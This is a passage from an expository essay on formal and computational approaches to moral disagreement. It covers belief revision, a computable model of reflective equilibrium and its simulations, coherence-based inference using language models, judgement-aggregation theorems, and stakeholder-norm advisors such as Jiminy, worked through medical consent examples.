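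The group has since worked mainly on richer arguments and degrees of belief. Its program ShadowAdjudicator, which the 2020 slides *Reasoning with Inconsistency* describe as "nascent", generates arguments with strengths attached and calls ShadowProver for the purely deductive parts. Giancola's dissertation, *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, develops the algorithm and a fuller logic of uncertain belief. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), the group's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also includes an adjudication framework by Rozek, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu that adds testimony.

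*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) takes up the objection about perception. In its opening example, Alice sees a blue cube on a table and Bob, looking through his glasses, sees an orange sphere. They cannot settle whom to believe by deductive logic alone. Two of the paper's three case studies connect the reasoners to a robot and to a computer model of human attention and perception. The third is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching is the better policy, but most people think otherwise, so a program that only gave the answer would not help them much. ShadowAdjudicator is meant to supply an argument that people can follow and a machine can check.

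The 2024 paper also connects this work to Leibniz, who wanted calculation to replace persuasion in serious disputes. Bringsjord went further in the 2021 paper, claiming that cognitive calculi and the techniques for using them fulfil Leibniz's dream. The Monty Hall problem suits that aim because the rules of the game supply all the premises, and anyone who accepts them can follow the proof to the answer. Couturat's objection still applies to the physician and the sister, who start from different premises.

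## Revising moral commitments until they fit together

The physician and the sister disagree, but one doctor can hold both of their principles. If the patient is clear-headed, needs the treatment and refuses it, that doctor has to give up some commitment, and more reports about the patient won't resolve the conflict. Logicians have studied how to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible. Moral philosophers have been more interested in making principles and verdicts support each other, which can mean giving up a lot.

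### Giving up as little as possible

The standard logical theory of belief revision is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set that contains everything that follows from it. Two operations do most of the work:

- **Contraction** gives up a claim, along with enough other claims that it no longer follows from the rest.
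- **Revision** adds a claim and gives up whatever would contradict it.

Revision reduces to contraction. To revise by p, the person contracts by ¬p, then adds p and draws the consequences.

Suppose the doctor believes N (the patient needs the treatment) and N → T (if so, the doctor treats), and therefore T. To give up T, the doctor must also give up N or N → T, because together they imply T. Giving up both would discard more than necessary. AGM contraction therefore uses the largest subsets of the doctor's beliefs that do not imply T. It selects the best of these and keeps the beliefs they all share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that exactly the contractions of this form satisfy six general conditions. The conditions do not determine which subsets are best.

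Gärdenfors and Makinson later filled this gap with epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of claims by how reluctantly a person would give them up. A claim cannot rank above its consequences, because nobody can keep a claim and give up what follows from it. When someone gives up p, they keep another belief q if and only if "p or q" ranks above p.

A set that contains all its consequences is no use for describing the doctor's conflict, since an inconsistent set of that kind contains every sentence. Many researchers therefore work with belief bases, which are plain lists of claims. One simple way to repair an inconsistent list is to start with the firmest claim and work down, keeping each claim that is consistent with those already kept. Take N and R (the patient refuses) as firm facts, and add three moral claims, written as before in terms of what the doctor does if they are followed:

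- Autonomy: R → ¬T
- Wellbeing: N → T
- Verdict: ¬T (do not treat this patient)

| Ranking, firmest first | Kept | Given up |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, Wellbeing, Verdict | Autonomy, Verdict | Wellbeing |
| Wellbeing, Autonomy, Verdict | Wellbeing | Autonomy, Verdict |
| Verdict, Wellbeing, Autonomy | Verdict, Autonomy | Wellbeing |

In the last row, the doctor ranks Wellbeing above Autonomy but still keeps Autonomy, because a confident verdict about one patient has already ruled Wellbeing out. If N is ranked last, the doctor keeps all three moral claims and absurdly concludes that the patient does not need the treatment. The procedure allows this unless someone adds a rule like Bench-Capon's, that facts outrank values.

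Removing a whole principle is crude, because a doctor who gives up "treat every patient who needs it" presumably still wants to treat those who need it and don't refuse. In AGM's original version, this weaker principle can survive because it follows from the stronger one and so was already among the doctor's beliefs. But "treat every patient who needs it except the one in bed four" was among them too, and it also avoids the conflict. Minimal change gives no reason to prefer the exception for refusals, so that preference requires some idea of what makes a principle a good one.

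The original version has another odd feature, which belief bases avoid. One of the six conditions, recovery, requires that someone who gives up a claim and then accepts it again gets all the old beliefs back. Suppose the doctor reads on a chart that a patient's temperature is 40°C and concludes that the patient has a fever. The chart turns out to belong to the next bed, so the doctor stops believing that the patient has a fever. Then a nurse feels the patient's forehead and reports a fever after all. By recovery, the doctor again believes that the temperature is 40°C, although the only evidence for that number was the wrong chart.

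AGM revision also always accepts the new claim. This suits a thermometer reading better than a moral argument the doctor has just heard, where it is often sensible to reject the new claim.

### Principles and verdicts

Nelson Goodman described a different kind of adjustment in the 1950s, using logic as his example. People defend a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and defend an inference by showing that it fits the rules. When the two conflict, they may revise either one. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they agree.

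According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted to start only from considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide well. A judgement that a doctor makes while afraid of a lawsuit would not qualify. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match these judgements and makes only minor changes to the judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may then revise any judgement. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully complete this process.

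A position can be consistent and still fall short of equilibrium if its verdicts are unrelated to each other. Equilibrium is a stricter standard than AGM's, but for decades nobody defined it precisely. For instance, it was unclear how many verdicts a person should give up for a simpler principle.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered such questions with a model of narrow reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. The model starts from a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These may imply a contradiction, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them.

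Each combination of commitments and theory gets three scores:

- **Account** measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point. Something the theory implies but the person has no view on costs 0.3.
- **Systematicity** rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting position remains. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed costs 1 point, and new commitments cost nothing.

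Every score has the form 1 − x². For account and faithfulness, x is the total cost divided by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. Squaring makes small misfits almost free and large ones expensive. The overall score, Z, is a weighted average. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used

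Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness.

The program starts with the initial commitments and picks the theory with the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything.

### A small run

Their examples use seven abstract sentences. A medical reading fits the logical relations between them:

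1. Doctors should do whatever a competent patient wants.
2. Doctors should save a patient's life whenever they can.
3. They should let a competent patient refuse a cosmetic operation.
4. They should let a competent patient refuse a life-saving operation.
5. They should operate on a competent, willing patient who would otherwise die.
6. They should force-feed a competent hunger striker who would otherwise die.
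7. They should operate on a dying, unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows.

The first principle, Wishes, implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. The second, Lives, implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The doctor starts by accepting all five verdicts and neither principle. These commitments are consistent, but none implies another.

The program's first theory consists of Lives together with sentence 3, about cosmetic surgery, as a second principle. This theory settles all seven sentences. It contradicts the doctor's verdict on life-saving operations, which costs 1 point, and it implies Lives and the denial of Wishes, on which the doctor had no view, which costs 0.3 each. The total is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948. Systematicity is 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980. The rest of the run goes as follows:

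| Step | What changes | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes Lives plus sentence 3 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | The doctor reverses the verdict on life-saving operations and accepts Lives | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | The theory becomes Lives alone | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | The doctor drops the verdict on cosmetic surgery | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
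| 5–6 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

At step 1, a theory containing only Lives would have scored just 0.952, because it leaves the cosmetic case unexplained. A theory that listed all five verdicts as principles would have fitted the doctor's views almost perfectly but scored 0.818, because it systematises very little.

The doctor ends with one principle and a set of commitments that match its content exactly. No other combination has a higher Z, so this is what Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium state. The result is strange, though, because the doctor gave up a perfectly good verdict for a gain of 0.001 in Z and now has no opinion on whether a competent patient may refuse cosmetic surgery. The gain exists only because account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the doctor would have kept the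 verdict.

Chance matters even more. At step 1, Wishes together with sentence 7 scores the same as the theory that the program chose, and the program breaks ties at random. If it had chosen the other theory, the doctor would have ended up letting patients refuse life-saving operations and leaving the hunger striker alone. The tie is correct, since the starting position is symmetrical and gives no reason to prefer one principle. But a doctor who wanted to know what to do about a competent refusal would get an answer chosen at random. Greater confidence in one verdict might provide a better way to break the tie, but the 2021 model gives all initial commitments equal weight. Beisbart and colleagues left out individual weights to keep the model simple and say the weights would be easy to add.

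They also proved that the process always reaches a fixed point, a state that neither kind of step changes. Each step takes the best available option and keeps the current one if it ties for best, so Z rises whenever anything changes. The process therefore can't return to an earlier state, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states. A fixed point need not be the best state overall, because the program never changes theory and commitments together and can stop at a state that only a simultaneous change would improve.

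In their own trials, fixed points rarely fell short of the highest possible Z. With 500 random starting positions on the same seven sentences, 95% of the fixed points reached it. With 500 random choices of weights, 88% did.

### Half a million set-ups

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tests the model much more thoroughly, comparing four variants. Two keep the squared scores, and two use the simpler form 1 − x, because nobody had given a reason for the squaring. Within each pair, one variant considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, as the original does. The other, local variant can change the attitude to only one sentence per step, which is closer to how people think and takes much less computation.

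They ran these variants on 200 randomly generated networks of arguments, with 20 random starting positions for each pool size and 36 combinations of weights, which makes 576,000 set-ups. Whenever a tie occurred, they followed every branch up to a limit. The table gives the percentage of branches with each result:

| Variant | Ended consistent | Repaired an inconsistent start | Reached a best state | Reached full equilibrium |
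|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, full search (original) | 70.8 | 45.9 | 75 | 8.8 |
| Linear, full search | 72.6 | 42.2 | 73 | 23.5 |
| Squared, local | 73.5 | 55.7 | 35 | 8.1 |
| Linear, local | 95.2 | 91.5 | 54 | 47.9 |

The first column makes the model look better than it is, because about 55% of the starting positions were already consistent. When the start was inconsistent, the original model removed the inconsistency less than half the time. When the start was consistent, Freivogel and Cacean found that 95.7% of its branches stayed consistent. The linear local variant looks far better, but its successful set-ups also tended to split into more branches. If each distinct endpoint of a set-up is counted only once, 82% of the variant's endpoints are consistent instead of 95.2%.

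The weights largely explain why the method sometimes leaves contradictions in place. In the linear variants, dropping a commitment that clashes with the theory raises account by a fixed amount and lowers faithfulness by a fixed amount, so whether to drop it depends only on which weight is heavier. Freivogel and Cacean proved that if account outweighs faithfulness, every best state is a full equilibrium and therefore consistent. If faithfulness outweighs account, the best states keep every initial commitment, including contradictory ones. The squared variants change more gradually between these extremes. The averages in the table combine both kinds of weighting, including some that a person seeking consistency would not choose.

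For this reason among others, Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs. No variant beat the others on every measure, and none did badly enough to be ruled out. Results varied with the weights, the network of arguments, the starting position and the size of the pool. The pools also held only six to nine sentences and their negations. A published reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so the full-search variants would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. Only a local variant could handle that, but the local variants reached a best state less often as the pools grew. The simulations therefore give little guidance about debates of realistic size, the kind people might want a program's help with.

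### Coherence as an optimisation problem

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, drops the distinction between theory and commitments and looks only at how well claims fit together in pairs. The method comes from work by the philosopher Paul Thagard. Its input is a list of claims and a number between −1 and 1 for each pair that is related, negative if the two claims conflict and positive if they agree. A program then divides the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. The score of a division is

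coherence = −(sum of the numbers for all pairs that the division separates).

Separating claims that conflict raises the score, and separating claims that agree lowers it. In the doctor's example, if Autonomy and Verdict agree (+1) and Wellbeing conflicts with both (−1 each), putting Wellbeing on its own scores 2, and putting Verdict on its own scores 0. The best division is therefore Autonomy and Verdict against Wellbeing.

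The score doesn't determine which group to accept, because swapping the labels "accepted" and "rejected" leaves it unchanged. Huntsman breaks the tie by giving priority to established facts. One example uses six claims about ending the war in Ukraine from a 2025 meeting between the American and Ukrainian presidents. The best of the 32 possible divisions scores 1.5. It puts three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side, and three about Russia's broken agreements on the other. Because one of the claims about Russia is a matter of historical record, Huntsman accepts that whole side, including the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless. But the division also separates three pairs of claims that mildly agree, and somebody could accept the history and still think diplomacy is the best way to peace.

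Huntsman's main addition is to automate the input. A language model extracts the claims from a text, then rates how consistent each related pair is from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore whether the claims are true. Huntsman usually repeats this 25 to 50 times and takes the median. Finding the best division is hard in general, but a program can solve it exactly for up to a few dozen claims. In *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025), Huntsman and Jewell Thomas tested whether language models can recover the right network of relations from a list of claims written to a template, and some did so very accurately.

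There is less evidence that the whole procedure gives good answers about real arguments. Huntsman tried it on four well-known disputes, including the oral argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The best division grouped seven claims by Robert Carter, who argued against segregation, with three by his opponent, Paul Wilson. In one of the three, Wilson admitted that the doctrine of "separate but equal" might not be valid. Huntsman concludes that the result mirrors the court's reasoning. However, in another, Wilson claimed that segregation harms Black children but that the harm is "legally insignificant". Anyone who accepted the whole group would have to accept this along with Carter's claim that segregation itself is unconstitutional. The outcome of the case was also known beforehand, so it's hard to say how much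 the method would have helped in 1953.

Checking for conflicts only between pairs creates a deeper problem, because three statements can conflict even when no two of them do. In the earlier example, the doctor's plan to treat one patient, promise to sit with another and lack of time for both formed a minimal unsatisfiable subset. An accurate rater would find no conflict between any two of them, so the program would accept all three.

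### Prejudices that fit together

Critics have long suspected that reflective equilibrium demands too little of the person who uses it. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, quote Richard Brandt's complaint that it "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Suppose a doctor respects men's refusals of treatment, overrides women's, and believes that equally competent patients should be treated equally. The doctor can make these views fit together just by adding the belief that women are less competent to decide. This doesn't require giving up any initial commitment, so the doctor's faithfulness remains perfect in the 2021 model.

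Starting from considered judgements doesn't prevent this, since a calm and well-informed person can be prejudiced, and it may even make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right convictions who is drawn to equality only weakly and without confidence. Rawls suggested discarding judgements in which people have little confidence, which in this case would remove the ones that might have changed the person's mind.

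Defenders usually reply that the objection applies only to narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, the doctor also has to consider psychological findings about competence, which would undermine the added belief about women, and evidence about how people form moral judgements. One study found that even professional philosophers' verdicts varied with the order and wording of the cases, and that reflection and expertise did not reduce the effect. Someone who learns this can discount the affected verdicts. The reply is convincing if the prejudice rests on a factual mistake, but if the doctor simply thinks that women's wishes matter less, psychology could not refute that view.

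To screen out bad judgements before the process starts, critics would need a moral standard for deciding which judgements are bad. Defenders answer that people should choose such a standard with all the arguments in front of them, as wide reflective equilibrium asks them to do.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the objection numerically by comparing 11,250 set-ups of the 2021 model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds a minimal set of axioms for the initial commitments and fits the commitments to them. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. Depending on the weights, the model moved less or more away from the initial commitments than the first procedure, and preserved inconsistencies more or less often than the second. It did best when account and systematicity had heavy weights.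 Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium need not be too conservative if people care enough about good theories. Beisbart and colleagues had likewise said that the answer depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

These results show that the method can move people away from where they started, but that doesn't answer Brandt's worry about prejudice, because a large change isn't necessarily an improvement. In the small run, the pressure for a simple theory led the doctor to overrule competent patients. The model's measure of systematicity is also easy to satisfy, because any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score, however little it implies. If a doctor's only commitments are that no patient's refusal ever counts and whatever follows from that, the principle accounts for every commitment and the starting position needs no change, so Z is exactly 1 and the process stops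 at once, whatever the weights.

Some defenders of the method accept cases like this but deny that they refute it. T. M. Scanlon holds that someone can search for reflective equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. Another person can review the search by asking which judgements the doctor started from, which alternatives the doctor considered, and whether the doctor chose well along the way. This defence is reasonable, but it means that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral position, and that the model's score cannot replace an assessment of the doctor's starting judgements.

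## Disagreement between people with different moral positions

The physician and the sister could each bring their principles and verdicts into equilibrium and still disagree about the clear-headed patient. A critic of automated moral reasoning can turn this into a general objection:

1. Two opposed moral positions can each be consistent.
2. Logic alone gives a reason to reject a position only if the position is inconsistent.
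3. So if two opposed positions are both consistent, logic alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Its importance depends on how often people who disagree hold consistent positions, and on whether they can appeal to anything besides logic.

### Testing the premises

The physician and the sister each hold a consistent position, which is enough to establish the first premise. Consistency is also a weak requirement. Ten logically independent yes-or-no moral questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, all of them consistent. Even if everybody agrees that a yes to the first question requires a yes to the second, 768 combinations remain.

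Real people hold many views at once, though, and rarely write out their premises. Suppose the sister has signed a form telling doctors not to resuscitate her, and expects them to obey it. She also says that saving a life always comes first. Once somebody adds the premise that resuscitation would save her life, a solver will find that no doctor could meet both demands if her heart stopped. She may never have noticed the conflict, because she has never thought about the form and the patient's illness together. Professionals make similar mistakes, as the teams that used Feng and colleagues' tool found.

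The sister must change something to resolve the inconsistency, but she doesn't have to move toward the physician's view. She could accept that competent refusals are binding, which would end the dispute. She could decide that only written refusals are binding, since the patient has written nothing. Or she could tear up the form. Either of the last two changes would make her consistent, and she would still want the patient treated. Gewirth hoped for a stronger result, a proof that any agent who denies certain rights is inconsistent, but his critics can reject its premises.

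The second premise is true, but only because of the word "alone". The physician and the sister share many beliefs about the illness, about what the patient has said, and probably about other patients. Each can argue from premises that the other accepts, and a prover can derive what follows from those premises. People who think the earth is flat can also stay consistent, by claiming that every photograph from space is a forgery. Logic alone does not refute them, but we don't conclude that the earth has no particular shape. So the argument from disagreement does not show that moral questions have no right answers. The comparison is limited, because astronomers can collect more evidence, while it is much less clear what would count as new evidence about whether autonomy outweighs life.

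### Relativism

Moral relativists deny that the two positions contradict each other. In Gilbert Harman's version, an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, much as a train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground.

This is easy to encode with two operators, O₁ for what the physician's framework requires and O₂ for what the sister's requires. O₁¬T and O₂T are consistent, even if each operator obeys axiom D. A prover finds a contradiction only if both claims use the same O. A relativist would consider that a mistake in formalisation, like using one symbol for two meanings of "autonomy".

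The usual objection to relativism is that it makes the disagreement disappear. The sister can admit that the physician's framework forbids treatment, since she thinks that framework is wrong. If her own claim is only about her framework, the physician can accept it too, and they have nothing left to argue about. Relativists can answer that the two still want incompatible things, because the physician can't both treat and not treat.

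That answer is useful to a programmer, who can store each person's claims under a separate operator and then check whether any available action would satisfy everyone. The check works whether or not relativism is true. In the case of the clear-headed patient, no action would satisfy both people, and the doctor still has to decide what to do.

### Voting on each claim

A group might try to settle such a question by combining its members' positions. Putting all the claims in one file produces a contradiction, so voting on each claim separately looks like a fair alternative.

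Suppose a doctor has treated a patient against her will, and three judges consider whether the doctor wronged her. They agree that the doctor did so if and only if her refusal was binding and the danger to her life was no excuse for ignoring it. On the two premises they disagree:

| | The refusal was binding | The danger was no excuse | The doctor wronged her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
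| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule that all three judges accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If each judge tossed a coin for each premise, 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 9%, would have this pattern. Majority votes on the details of the military scenario would have the same problem.

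Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a cleverer voting rule would not help. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the conjunction of those claims, and the negations of all of these. No procedure for combining their judgements meets all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of individual positions, as long as each position is complete and consistent.
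- **Collective rationality:** the group's position is also complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which position.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a claim depends only on the individuals' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The proof is short for three judges. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a claim matters, and the same number has the same effect on every claim. In the table, each premise has two votes and the conclusion has one. Suppose two votes are enough for acceptance. Then one vote is not enough, because otherwise the group would accept both a claim and its negation whenever the judges split two to one. The group therefore accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, which is inconsistent. Now suppose two votes are not enough. Then one vote must be enough, because the group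 has to accept either a claim or its negation. The group therefore rejects both premises and accepts the conclusion, which is also inconsistent.

Every solution gives up one of the conditions. The judges could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which gives up systematicity. They would then find that the doctor wronged the patient, although two of the three think otherwise. They could vote only on the conclusion and clear the doctor, but then the group has no position on the premises and can't explain its verdict. They could accept only what is unanimous, but in this case they agree only on the rule they started with. Or they could let the most senior judge decide, which gives up anonymity.

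### Arrow's theorem and the 2021 adjudicator

An older theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow concerns rankings instead of yes-or-no claims. Suppose three relatives rank the options of treating now, waiting, and never treating. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers waiting, then never, then now, and the third prefers never, then now, then waiting. Two of the three prefer now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never, and two prefer never to now, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

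Arrow considered procedures that turn any combination of individual rankings into one group ranking without such circles. He required that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that, with at least three options and finitely many voters, the only procedures that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular voter's preferences.

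Bringsjord and colleagues report that people have told them Arrow's theorem applies to their adjudicator. They give two reasons why it does not. The first is that their agents send formulas and supporting arguments, not just preferences. This is a good reply as far as Arrow's own theorem goes, since reports about who is inside a building are not rankings.

The second reason Bringsjord and colleagues give is that the adjudicator is "at least essentially" a dictator in Arrow's sense, though they would rather call it a benevolent dictator or a philosopher king. Arrow's result applies only where there is no dictator, so they conclude that it does not apply to their approach. But Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, whereas the adjudicator is the procedure that turns the agents' reports into a verdict. It submits no report of its own and has no preferred verdict before the reports arrive. If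 turning reports into a verdict were enough to make it a dictator, any vote-counting machine would be one too, and Arrow's condition would exclude every procedure. Bringsjord and colleagues also stress that the adjudicator considers the agents' arguments, whereas an Arrovian dictator gets their way whatever the others think.

They also discuss theorems by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which are closer to their problem because the theorems concern judgements. They again answer that the adjudicator weighs the agents' arguments. However, richer input does not by itself avoid an impossibility theorem. At least one of the theorem's conditions has to fail, and they do not identify which.

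An adjudicator that worked as described would give up systematicity, because whether it accepted a claim would depend on the reasons for the claim, and therefore on what the agents think about other matters. This is a sensible condition to give up, since a good judge considers reasons.

The paper's definitions instead count believers one claim at a time. Three devices can stand in for the three judges, and clauses 2 and 5 of the doctrine of double effect for the two premises, with the other clauses treated as settled. Two devices believe that clause 2 holds, two believe that clause 5 holds, and only one believes both. The other two must then believe that the doctrine does not permit the action. By these definitions, the adjudicator believes at level 3 that clause 2 holds, that clause 5 holds, and that the doctrine's conditions are not all met, so the method used this way can produce inconsistent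 beliefs.

A designer could prevent this by having the adjudicator take only the clauses from the devices and work out the rest itself, which seems to be the intention. This is the judges' option of voting on the premises, which again gives up systematicity. The choice does not arise in the published scenario because only clause 2 is in dispute. In their acknowledgements, Bringsjord and colleagues thank the US Office of Naval Research for supporting their "current efforts to surmount" Arrow's theorem and its descendants, so they apparently considered the problem unsolved.

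### The Jiminy advisor

A group can also combine positions by letting their arguments interact. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, propose a component that gives moral advice to a device on behalf of everyone with a stake in what the device does. They want to avoid deciding by majority or always putting the law, the manufacturer or the user first.

Since the stakeholders can't be present whenever a device has to act, each supplies norms in advance. Some norms impose obligations, some classify things (for example, "a signature counts as a contract"), and some grant permissions, which serve as exceptions to obligations. The program chains norms into arguments and evaluates the arguments by Dung's method. Facts, classifications and permissions take priority over obligations.

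In the worked case, a smart speaker in Norway has collected data that point to a grave danger to society. The stakeholders have these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. A company that does business legally in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. |
| The household | A device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy. A device with information about a grave danger should report it to the authorities. |
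| The manufacturer | A device that detects a grave danger should collect data without the users' explicit permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. |

The program first works out what each stakeholder would recommend on its own. The household's two norms, privacy and reporting, conflict, and the encoding lets privacy defeat reporting but not the reverse, so the household recommends protecting privacy. The law recommends complying with the law, and the manufacturer recommends collecting data without permission. The encoding treats any two of these recommendations as incompatible.

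Next, the program puts all the arguments into one framework, and two preferred extensions remain. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger, and in the other it protects privacy.

The third step is more interesting because the program pools the norms themselves, which allows arguments that no stakeholder could have built alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business legally in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. In this case the new argument makes matters worse, and there are now three preferred extensions:

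- comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the danger
- collect data without permission and report the danger
- comply with the GDPR and protect privacy

The advisor ranks the stakeholders only at the fourth step, using its own rules, which depend on the circumstances. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects user data. The law also outranks the household if there is a grave danger; otherwise, the household outranks the law. This ranking leaves only the first of the three extensions, so the speaker reports the danger.

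Pooling norms can also succeed without ranking the stakeholders. In a variant of the case, Liao and colleagues replace the norm about the GDPR with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's classification triggers that permission, which defeats the argument for privacy. The program then recommends complying with the law and reporting the danger. This is the most attractive part of the design, because one stakeholder's knowledge determines what another stakeholder's norms imply.

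In the main case, though, a ranking decides the outcome, and Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied it. The outcome also depends on a questionable encoding that makes complying with the law incompatible with protecting privacy. One would expect the two to be compatible in a country that enforces the GDPR. Because the encoding makes them incompatible, the law's priority over the household defeats the argument for privacy and so reinstates the argument for reporting. If the encoding allowed both, the same norms and ranking would lead the speaker to protect privacy and not report the danger.

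*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system, which ranked values instead of stakeholders. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. The law's norms favour calling the police, the parents want the house to tell them instead of the police, and the manufacturer does not want to report its customers. The ranking puts legality first and health last, but each side promotes several values, so the program also needs a way to compare sets of values.

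One method checks whether each side has a value that matches or outranks every value on the other. Only the side that wants to call the police has one, legality, so it wins. Another method, roughly speaking, judges each side by its lowest value. Health is on both sides, so the result is a tie. The paper also notes that in any system of this kind, a stakeholder who writes norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

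### Common ground through exceptions

In *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) assume that people state their rules too broadly and would accept exceptions if someone pointed them out. They do not rank the people who disagree. Each rule is a Horn rule, which has one or more conditions joined by "and", and a single conclusion.

In one example, a police robot in a supermarket finds a child smoking where smoking is banned. One person's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity. Another's is to call the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees that the robot should not call both. The algorithm follows the legal maxim that a specific law overrides a general one, so it restricts the first rule to illegal activity by adults and leaves the second unchanged.

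Ozaki and colleagues define a common ground by six conditions. Its rules must be coherent, and they must be equivalent to the original rules if those were coherent. It must not contain the direct opposite of anyone's rule. Each of its rules must be a version of a rule someone proposed, and all of each person's rules must be included, at least in a weakened form. The sixth condition rules out irrelevant restrictions. Without it, the algorithm could resolve the clash by having the robot call the police only when its battery is low.

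The algorithm looks for a specific rule that clashes with a more general one. It narrows the general rule by adding the opposite of one of the specific rule's extra conditions, keeps every version that works, and repeats this until no clash remains. Ozaki and colleagues proved that it always finds a common ground, reasonably fast, if no rule is redundant, the rules do not form a cycle, and a suitable exception can reconcile any two rules that conflict. If any of these requirements fails, there may be no common ground. There can also be more than one common ground.

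The results for the physician and the sister depend heavily on wording. Here are four ways of writing their rules for a patient who is competent, refuses the treatment and needs it to survive:

| Physician: do not treat if the patient … | Sister: treat if the patient … | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is competent, refuses and needs it | needs it | The sister's rule no longer covers competent refusals |
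| is competent and refuses | is competent, refuses and needs it | The physician's rule no longer covers patients who need the treatment |
| is competent, refuses and needs it | is competent, refuses and needs it | Outright conflict, so the algorithm returns nothing |
| is competent and refuses | needs it | Both rules stay as they are |

In the first two rows, whoever wrote the narrower rule prevails. The last row has the most natural wording and the worst result. The definition of coherence compares two rules only if meeting one rule's conditions guarantees meeting the other's. A competent patient can refuse the treatment without needing it, and a patient can need it without refusing, so the two rules count as coherent. The doctor discovers the clash only when a competent patient refuses treatment they need.

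Preferring the narrower rule makes sense in the robot example because the second person thought of a kind of case that the first had overlooked, but neither the physician nor the sister has overlooked anything. Ozaki and colleagues describe their method as limited and do not claim to solve moral conflicts in general. When rules conflict outright, they suggest that the people involved are not ready to look for common ground and should first consider whether they have missed any exceptions.

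### Whether reflection brings people together

Neither Jiminy nor the search for common ground changes people's convictions. If people first revised their own positions carefully, those positions might end up closer together.

Simulations with Beisbart and colleagues' formal model of reflective equilibrium give this some support. They used 13,000 random networks of arguments about seven sentences, each with a pair of random starting positions. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of those 2,444 pairs, or about 27%.

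Requiring two people to reach identical positions is a strict standard, so the simulations also tested whether one person could consistently hold both positions in a pair. This was true of only 7% of the pairs at the start, but of 31% at the end. However, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible. The pressure towards systematic theories probably explains most of the improvement, because people who want a theory that is both simple and informative have few to choose from.

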